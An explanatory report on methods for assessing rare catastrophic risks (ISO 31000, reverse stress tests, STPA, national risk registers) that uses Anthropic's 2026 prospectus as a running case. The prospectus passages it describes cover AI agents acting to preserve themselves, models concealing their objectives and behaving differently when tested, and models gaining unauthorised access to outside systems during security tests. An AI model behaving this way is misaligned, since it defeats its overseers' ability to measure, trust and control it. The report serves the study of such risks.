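# How organisations assess and prepare for rare catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI

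## What an existential threat is and how organisations assess risk

An existential threat to an organisation is an event or trend that could end it, such as a fraud that wipes out a bank's capital or a product that poisons its buyers. Most such events are rare. Many have never happened to the organisation assessing them, and a few have never happened to anyone. Nuclear operators, insurers, banks and civil protection agencies have spent decades developing procedures to assess such threats, and in the last few years the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to write their own. People also use "existential" for dangers to humanity, and a single corporate document may now cover both kinds.

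### The Anthropic prospectus

One such document is the prospectus that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, meaning that it trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which listed in June. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

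The best-known sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing, quoted at length in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), describes a concern rather than a forecast. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have worried that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without adequate safeguards, especially if somebody misuses, copies or weaponises it or lets it operate with a high degree of autonomy.

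Anthropic describes several ways such harm could happen. One is human misuse. Anthropic writes that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Harm could also come from AI agents, which are models that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. An agent might do damage at scale because its developers specified its objective badly, because its aims diverge from what people intended, or because it acts to preserve itself. The worst version is known as loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

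A less familiar passage in Anthropic's S-1 concerns the company's internal use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model used internally could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. Developers rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, including dangerous things, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in a draft that leaked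 in September, called this a significant limitation on its ability to assess safety.

Much of the risk section covers more common financial risks, which can destroy a company even if none of its AI models misbehave. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop paying at any time, but the company has signed contracts for chips and data centres that it cannot cancel. In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik puts the total for these contracts at roughly $500 billion, while Mills gives a figure of $750 billion for computing commitments. Mills explains that if revenue fell and Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also default on other agreements, have to repay debt early and lose access to the computers it runs on.

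Harm from AI can also become a commercial danger, through legal liability and damage to a company's reputation. Anthropic expects that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, and that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* includes the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

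### How critics and investors read it

The page count is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic believes its products to be. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out something material, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that presumably poses no existential threat, ranks second in the chart that Mills published, with 50,400 words.

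The filing's content is more informative, but readers disagree about how frank it is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, since Mills compares the filing with what other companies tell investors and Mowshowitz compares it with the danger as he sees it. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. None of the passages that reporters quoted from the prospectus includes such an estimate.

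Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic, and leaves out the harm its products might do to everyone else. He proposes that the company file a separate "Public Risk Statement", and points to a register of 103 AI risks he has assembled with Oxfam, which records who was harmed by each. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor in Poland whose skills faded through reliance on software. Neither case, as he describes them, involves an Anthropic product, so the register is a better guide to the industry's harms than to this company's. Chakravorti himself observes that a prospectus exists to inform investors, so his complaint is really about which documents the law requires.

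Other critics object more to Anthropic's conduct than to its wording. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race toward increasingly autonomous AI, even though it admits that safety may not keep up, and he called this a matter of governance. Public shareholders will have little say in that governance because, Hiltzik reports, a single share controlled jointly by the seven founders always carries 50.1% of the votes. A public statement released the day before trading began, which has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, accuses Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments. This description comes from *AISN #86*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.

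Anthropic declined to answer Hiltzik's questions, citing the rules that restrict what a company may say during a share offering. In a letter to prospective shareholders, however, the founders said they had set up the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson claimed it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models.

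Amodei gave the fullest answer on 19 November, the first day of trading. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that he called the pull between safety and progress one of the company's central tensions, and compared its policy to choosing to drive a 200-mile-an-hour car at 90 while working out how to do so safely. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can rely on a speedometer, whereas Anthropic has told its investors that its own measurement tools may be getting worse.

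Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher; with private placements it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors may have thought the danger was small, or they may have reasoned that a disaster that killed everyone would leave them no worse off for holding the shares, in which case the risk should not affect the price. The strong demand is therefore not good evidence that the danger is small. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research, commenting on the leaked draft in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought the more immediate issue for investors was how misbehaving models would affect the company's ability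 to grow.

### Threats to a firm, to society and to humanity

Noren is talking about a threat to a business, Chakravorti about harm to the public, and Mowshowitz about the end of humanity. Anthropic's own wording also varies a little. The risks are to humanity in the sentence ABC News reproduces, but "to society" in the one Hiltzik quotes, which he takes to mean extinction. A society can suffer terribly and recover, so the terms need to be defined.

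- An **existential threat** to an organisation is an event or trend that could end that organisation.
- A **catastrophic risk** is a risk of very large harm to society, up to and including the end of humanity. Writers set the lower limit in very different places. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, introducing the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought 10,000 deaths clearly too few for a global catastrophe and 10 million clearly enough.
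- An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A firm can fail without hurting many people outside it. Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid losses that came to about £827 million, more than the bank's capital. The Bank of England declined to rescue it. The Dutch group ING bought it for £1 and took on its obligations to depositors. Shareholders lost their investment and some bondholders lost heavily, but other banks operated much as before.

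A firm can also survive a disaster it caused. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. It sold businesses and shrank, but remained independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001. If company survival were the only measure, Bhopal would rank as a less serious event than Leeson's trades.

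The usual way to close this gap is through the courts, which make firms pay for harm to others, usually after it has happened. Four advocacy groups are trying to get courts to act earlier. The Center for AI Safety reports that on 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, to stop conduct they call illegal before it leads to disaster.

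Human extinction would end every company, but the end of a company almost never threatens humanity. A firm that considers only threats to its own survival will therefore include human extinction on its list of risks but have no reason to rank it above bankruptcy.

### Exposed, source or protector

What an organisation can do about a hazard depends on whether it is exposed to the hazard, creates it, or protects others from it. A hospital exposed to cyberattacks cannot do much about how many people want to attack it, so it works on its defences and on treating patients when the computers are down. A chemical company is the source of the hazard in its tanks, so it can reduce the hazard itself by storing less, changing the process or shutting the plant. A civil protection agency has to protect the people who live near the tanks, many of whom never agreed to the risk, and plan for failures by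 companies that it does not run.

Anthropic is exposed to risk, a source of it and, in part, a protector against it. Hackers, departing customers and the backlash from someone else's accident could all harm it. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. In September it disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A prospectus deals mainly with exposure, because its readers are about to own part of the company, while a frontier safety framework deals with the developer as a source of risk. A company that does good work on one of these has not thereby shown that it does good work on the other.

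### The ISO 31000 cycle

Whatever its position, an organisation can follow the same basic procedure. The most widely used general version is ISO 31000, a guideline that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2009 and revised in 2018. It rests on a definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The organisation first settles its scope and the criteria by which it will judge, and then works through a cycle:

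1. **Identify.** It lists what could happen, from what causes and with what results. A danger that it misses here drops out of every later step.
2. **Analyse.** It estimates how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be, given the safeguards already in place.
3. **Evaluate.** It compares those estimates with its criteria and decides which risks call for action.
4. **Treat.** It gives up the activity, removes the source of the danger, makes the event less likely or less harmful, shares the loss with somebody else (usually an insurer), or knowingly keeps the risk.
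5. **Monitor.** It checks whether the safeguards work and whether the world has changed, and goes round again.

Analysis is easy to confuse with evaluation. Analysts might find that an accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and that finding could be true or false. Evaluation means judging whether that chance is too high, and two organisations with the same estimate may reasonably disagree.

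In Anthropic's case, the prospectus mostly covers the identification step of the cycle. Capability evaluations are part of analysis, though they measure what a model could do without estimating how likely anyone is to be harmed by it. Amodei's slower driving is a treatment that falls between reducing the risk and giving up the activity. If insurers cannot cover a catastrophe, Anthropic largely cannot share the loss. The company then bears whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and the public bears the risk of any harm beyond the company's means.

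### Why ordinary risk management says little about rare events

Large companies usually run this cycle through enterprise risk management, which handles all of an organisation's risks in one system overseen by its board. Each department typically lists its risks in a register, scores them for likelihood and consequence, and reports the highest-scoring ones upward. The scores are often plotted on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. This process works well for losses that recur.

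A hypothetical delivery company is worth $300 million. Its vans have 200 accidents a year at an average cost of $4,000, so it should expect to lose 200 × $4,000 = $800,000 a year. It also has a fuel depot with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an explosion that would do $800 million of damage. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives 0.001 × $800 million, which is also $800,000 a year, so the two risks are equal by that measure. But the company can pay for its van accidents out of revenue every year, while a single explosion would do more damage than the whole company is worth. The long-run average is a poor guide to the explosion risk because the company would not survive to spread the loss over later years.

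The records are also much more useful for estimating the rate of frequent accidents than the chance of an explosion. If accidents happen independently, one year's count of 200 gives the underlying rate to within about 14%, at 95% confidence. Suppose that the depot has run for twenty years without an explosion. The probability of such a record is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, if the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 per year, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if it is 1 in 100. The record is therefore little help in distinguishing the two cases, although the expected loss in the second is ten times as large, at $8 million a year.

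Managers can learn from frequent losses in ways they cannot learn from rare ones. If a company trains its drivers and accidents fall, it has some reason to think the training worked. It is harder to tell whether a new valve at its depot prevents explosions, because an explosion was unlikely anyway. Barings had thousands of records of ordinary trading losses, but they held no information about what would happen when one man both placed the trades and ran the office that should have checked them.

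The last difficulty is the scale of consequences. Enterprise risk management starts from the enterprise's objectives, and a typical scale ends at "threatens the survival of the company". The depot explosion, an explosion ten times larger and human extinction would all go in that top category. This hardly matters for the delivery company, since no van or depot could do such harm. But if a company whose products could do it uses the same scale, its worst case will score no higher than running out of money.

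## Finding threats that have no precedent

Identification comes first in the ISO 31000 cycle, and it is the hardest step to check because a list of risks doesn't show which dangers nobody thought of. An organisation's own records reveal little about events it has never experienced. Horizon scanning and scenario analysis are meant to overcome this limit by working forward from the present. Pre-mortems and reverse stress tests start with a disaster and work back to its causes. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis to look for ways an organisation could lose control of a system that seems to be under control.

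### Working forward from the present

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change that might matter later. A team decides which subjects to watch and how far ahead to look, collects material, discards what seems irrelevant, and passes the rest to someone who can order an investigation. The Business Continuity Institute is a professional body for people who keep organisations running through disruptions. Its *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* recommends national risk registers, daily news, regulatory changes and lessons from major incidents as material, and warns that firms' own priorities differ from the threats that governments identify, which can leave firms unprepared. Scanning only picks up what somebody has already noticed and written down. It also turns up far more than anyone can follow up, so the results depend heavily on what the team discards.

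Hazard lists record the lessons of past accidents. In the 1960s, chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study to identify hazards that were not yet on such lists. The team goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For reverse flow, the engineers have to ask what would cause it and where the liquid would go, even if it has never happened in that pipe. They usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss harmful combinations, and they will miss anything that is not on the drawings.

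Scenario analysis links events into a story. The team picks a question and a date, lists the forces that could shape the answer, chooses the few that are important and uncertain, and combines them into several accounts of the future. It then asks how its plans would fare in each. The UK government has produced five such accounts of AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. An official quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* hopes that departments will use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning.

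Five stories can cover only a few of the possible futures. Six uncertain forces with three possible values each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so the team has to choose, and it will probably choose the ones it finds believable. Detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition can never make an event more likely.

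Scenarios may also lead to no action. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), many predictions and scenarios about advanced AI already exist, but governments underuse them because nobody has turned them into statements of what a government must be able to do.

### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team hears a plan and imagines that it has ended in disaster. Working alone, each member spends a few minutes writing down why. They read out their reasons in turn and then revise the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's project find it easier when they are asked to.

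In an experiment published in 2010, Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a swine flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but it does not show that they found the right flaws. Klein has also cited a 1989 study as evidence that imagining an outcome as certain helps people identify its causes correctly. That study measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, but did not check whether the reasons were right.

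In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a shock, such as a recession, and calculates what it would lose. Banks may be tempted to choose a shock they would survive, so after the 2008 financial crisis UK regulators also required them to run **reverse stress tests**, which start from the bank's failure and work back to what could cause it. The regulators count a bank as having failed once its business plan is no longer viable. This can happen while the bank still has capital, if customers and lenders lose confidence and refuse to deal with it. The bank then has to judge how likely each route to failure is and act on any it finds unacceptably likely.

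Take a hypothetical bank with $10 billion of deposits and $1 billion of shareholders' capital. It holds $1 billion in cash, $6 billion in long-term government bonds and $4 billion in loans that it cannot sell quickly. The test might run as follows:

1. **The bank has failed because it could not pay its depositors.** Withdrawals must have exceeded its $1 billion of cash plus whatever it could raise on its bonds in time.
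2. **Why did so many depositors want their money at once?** Those with state insurance had little reason to hurry. But $7 billion of the deposits belong to a few hundred companies in one industry, far above the insured limit, and their managers talk to each other. They would all leave if they came to believe that the bank owed more than it owned.
3. **What would make them believe that?** A loss of $1 billion, which would use up the bank's capital.
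4. **What could cost the bank $1 billion?** A quarter of its loans would have to become worthless, or its bonds would have to lose a sixth of their value. If the bonds fall by about 6% for each percentage point that interest rates rise, a rise of 16.7 ÷ 6, or about 2.8 points, is enough.
5. **Could rates rise that far?** American rates on medium-term government bonds rose by about that much in 2022.

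The bank has now traced a possible failure to its safest-looking assets and a loyal group of customers in one industry. It could switch to shorter-term bonds, hedge against rising rates, take fewer deposits from that industry, or arrange in advance to borrow against its bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed in much the same way in March 2023. Rising rates had cut the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were uninsured and came from technology companies and their investors. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

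A team can stop asking questions too early, for instance when it reaches a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone in the room. The starting point also matters, especially when the firm is a source of danger. Union Carbide survived Bhopal, so a test that started from the company's collapse might never have led anyone to consider a gas leak. An AI developer that wants to find dangers to the public has to start from harm to the public.

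### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Working backward from a catastrophe often leads to something that broke, such as a valve or a bank's balance sheet. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a likely example. Its software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

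To apply STPA to the hypothetical delivery company's fuel depot, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the conditions that lead to them, such as petrol outside the tank. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the managers down to the pump, and what information comes back up. Next they ask how each control action, such as stopping the pump, could be dangerous. The operator might fail to do it, do it when it is unsafe, do it too early or too late, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. Finally they ask why a sensible operator would make each of these mistakes.

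One answer is that the gauge has stuck, as happened while a tank was filling at the Buncefield oil depot north of London in December 2005. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work either, so petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded. An operator who sees a steady reading has no obvious reason to intervene, so the analysts would look for another way to tell him that the tank is full.

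STPA takes a lot of expert time and gives no probabilities. It also covers only the losses the analysts listed at the start and the control relationships they know about, which is a serious limit when people use a system in ways its designers did not expect.

### How the UK builds its national risk register

Governments have to search for threats on behalf of a whole country. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026 for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations.

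Candidates come mainly from government departments, which consult scientists, intelligence agencies and other specialists. A risk enters the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* only if it could substantially affect safety, security or critical systems at a national level, according to an older edition. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, runs the process. Each risk has a lead department, and experts from outside that department challenge the assessment.

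The department writes a **reasonable worst-case scenario**, which is the worst version of an event that could plausibly happen, leaving out highly unlikely variations. A local council can do more with a specific flood, including its depth and the number of homes under water, than with a general warning about flooding. Analysts then estimate how likely the scenario is over a fixed period and score its impact from 1 to 5 on several measures, including deaths, economic cost and damage to essential services. In the 2023 edition, the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so disasters that killed 2,000 people and 20 million people would have scored the same on that measure.

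Leaving out highly unlikely variations keeps the work manageable but also excludes some of the most harmful events. An event can still be included without a precedent. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), for example, has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK.

AI entered the register in the same edition, as a "chronic risk". CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* describes this as a long-term threat, unlike an acute one such as a terrorist attack. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023).

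In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the new edition to Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announces seven new risks. They include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the department links to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. In these entries, AI makes a familiar kind of attack worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. Another new risk is a "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the worldwide CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

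In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all its risks under review and that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's announcement names five of the seven additions, and none of those five is a loss-of-control scenario. The chronic classification matters because emergency planners work from acute scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* identifies only one active route in the UK for preparing for an acute AI emergency, and attributes this to the chronic label.

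The label looks less suitable after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems on their own. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to prepare the country better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers.

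### Pandemic planning as a test of the method

Covid-19 tested the register more severely than any exercise. The 2017 edition had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. In the reasonable worst case, an influenza pandemic would cause symptoms in up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For an emerging disease, planners expected several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19, which was caused by a new coronavirus. The planners had listed this kind of danger under emerging diseases, but had foreseen deaths on this scale only under influenza.

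Influenza was a sensible choice for the main scenario, since it had caused four pandemics in about a century, but that choice also determined which responses planners prepared. Influenza spreads so quickly that health workers have little time to trace contacts, and the government assumed in its 2011 strategy that trying to halt a pandemic would waste resources. Planners concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. They did much less to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, which can work better against a disease with a longer incubation period. Health authorities had used such measures in 2003 to contain SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus.

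In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service and local emergency bodies acted out their response to a severe influenza pandemic. The evaluators concluded that the UK's plans and capacity could not cope with a pandemic on that scale. They drew 22 lessons, and the authorities had fully acted on eight of them when Covid-19 arrived. But the exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, when containment was no longer an option, so it could reveal shortages in hospitals and care homes but not the lack of a plan for stopping the disease. Participants in Exercise Alice, a smaller coronavirus exercise held in February 2016, did raise questions about quarantine and contact tracing.

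The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, found in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that even its influenza strategy was out of date. Planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario and focused more on managing a disaster's effects than on preventing it. They had paid too little attention to how one problem sets off others, and scientific advisers had faced too little challenge. Hallett recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and bring in outsiders to challenge its assumptions.

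The right scenario is easy to pick afterwards, and no government could write a detailed plan for every possible virus. Planning around how a disease spreads and how long people carry it before falling ill would need fewer scenarios and depend less on guessing which disease will emerge. The UK government (2026) says it now updates its assessments dynamically. That should help when a known threat grows, but updating a worst case frequently still leaves planners with only one scenario.

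### Classifying threats by what they would damage

A classification can reveal problems that are hard to see in a list of causes. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes describing each catastrophe by the critical system it disrupts, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In an asteroid strike, the critical system is the food supply, the spread mechanism is dust in the atmosphere, and the prevention failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

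They sorted eight hypothetical catastrophes in this way, including weaponised AI. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war are very different threats, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests, so one way of producing food without much sunlight might help against all of them. The classification also led them to ask how society would function if people had to restrict contact during a pandemic. This was two years before the first Covid-19 lockdown, for which the UK had no plan.

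Researchers can use the classification to search for new threats by picking a combination of system and spread mechanism that no known scenario fits and asking what would fit it. The framework is less practical for prevention failures, because distinguishing between them quickly turns one scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that follows poor surveillance of animal diseases needs different precautions from one that starts with a laboratory accident. Avin and colleagues accept that a complete list of global catastrophic risks may not be achievable.

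### Searching for threats from advanced AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) was an early attempt to bring such methods to AI developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Koessler and Schuett started from an international standard on risk assessment and looked for techniques that cover harm to society as well as harm to a business, and that can handle rare, severe events. They left out techniques for checking hardware reliability or for keeping people reliable at routine tasks.

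Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries and narrowed them to ten that AI developers could use. Three are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, taxonomies of risk, and the fishbone method, in which a team draws a diagram from a harm back to its sources by repeatedly asking how it might occur. Of these, they recommended taxonomies most strongly, partly because they provide input for other techniques. They only "encouraged" the use of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and the ten don't include pre-mortems or reverse stress tests. They warned that even the full set would be insufficient without tests of dangerous capabilities. The review contains no trial in which a developer found more hazards by using the techniques.

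Taxonomies tend to repeat what people already worry about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from a system succeeding or failing, and whether it follows a direct path or arises from feedback. He then maps a path from hazard to harm for each risk, which can suggest where to put safeguards. But he chose the six because people commonly discuss them, and three of them also because developers already test for them. The labels also leave room for judgement. Chin classes an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons as having "internalized" reach, which he defines as harm mostly confined to those involved in the activity, even though most victims of such an attack would have no part in it.

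Wisakanto and others (2025) tried to search for unprecedented threats more systematically by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. According to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors start with a taxonomy of the AI system's "aspects" instead of a set of familiar attacks. The aspects fall into four groups: what the system can do, what it knows about, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as using the internet), and which parts of society it could affect.

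For each aspect, the assessors ask how it could limit or enable a harm, how it interacts with the others, and what could go wrong if the system were good or bad at the task. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account might commit fraud skilfully, or pay the same invoice a thousand times by mistake. The assessors trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the features of the system that would make them possible. They then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions.

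This should turn up hazards that a list of well-known attacks would miss, since nobody has to think of the attack first. It can also take a lot of work. A system with 30 aspects has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so assessors still have to decide which interactions to examine. Jackson and colleagues call the result a robust and defensible method, but Wisakanto is one of them, and their summary includes no comparison with other ways of searching.

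The Belfer Center at Harvard took the opposite approach in October 2026 and examined a single disaster in depth, publishing a pre-mortem on a major act of AI-enabled terrorism. It defined such an act by the thresholds in California's frontier AI law, such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the team hoped to help prevent such an attack, or at least to better inform the debate after one.

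Casper says such an attack would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, all areas that developers and government institutes already test. It would also probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model or an open-weight one. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer that keeps them closed controls all access to the model and can combine several layers of safeguards, which Casper thinks work very well, though not perfectly, when the developer uses all of them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its safeguards are much less reliable. He estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months.

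Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because AI systems have already carried some out. He is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, because researchers publish less about it and no major incident has occurred.

The second finding is more useful because governments can use it to decide which models deserve more attention. The first mostly confirms the existing list, which may be too narrow. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI laboratories to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN ones and to hire experts on terrorism. An attack with conventional weapons can meet the Belfer Center's threshold for a major attack, as the 2004 Madrid train bombings did by killing more than 190 people.

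### Why the list stays open for AI

Engineers can list nearly all the ways a nuclear reactor can fail. Most of the radioactive material is in the fuel, and to reach the public it has to get through the fuel's metal cladding, the cooling system's walls and the containment building. The fuel overheats only if it produces too much heat or the plant removes too little. Engineers can check how each component's failure would affect heating, cooling or a barrier, and they can diagram how failures combine using fault trees. The design changes slowly, so the list stays useful for decades.

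Even a complete list of the ways a system can fail can leave out some of the causes. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant lost the electrical power it needed for cooling, a failure that nuclear engineers had studied for decades. The operator had not adequately prepared for the cause, a tsunami about 14 metres high at a plant whose defences assumed about 6.

Jackson and colleagues give three reasons why AI is different. A general-purpose system can do so many things that nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. Its abilities can improve suddenly, which changes the likelihood of harms already identified. And the same model may be harmless or dangerous depending on what people do with it and where they use it. AI has no equivalent of a reactor's fuel, which sits behind barriers that every accident must cross. Looking for hazards can also create them, as happened when Anthropic's models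 got into outside systems during security tests.

Assessors may get closer to a complete list by starting with what people need to survive rather than with possible causes of catastrophe. People need food, water, breathable air and protection from disease and violence, and a catastrophe has to threaten at least one of these. A list of critical systems, such as Avin and colleagues', is therefore much shorter than a list of everything an AI system might do. Protecting the food supply is worthwhile whatever the cause of the danger. However, a developer cannot use the list to determine whether its next model creates a new way to cause one of these harms.

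An organisation can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so if it has also found half of all hazards, the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about 10 unknown. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and its estimate is too low if both teams overlook the obscure ones. Two teams of AI researchers who have read the same papers will produce similar lists for that reason alone, and may wrongly calculate that they have found nearly everything.

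## Breaking a catastrophe into steps to estimate its probability

Once an organisation has identified a possible catastrophe, it has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, often without past cases to count. The hypothetical delivery company's fuel depot has never exploded, but gauges stick and switches fail fairly often, and engineers have records of thousands of such failures. If they can work out which combinations of failures would lead to an explosion, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities of the individual failures. This method is called **probabilistic risk assessment**.

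### Fault trees and event trees

A **fault tree** is a diagram that works backward from an accident to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the technique in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. Analysts write the accident at the top, ask what would be enough to cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach failures for which they have data. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

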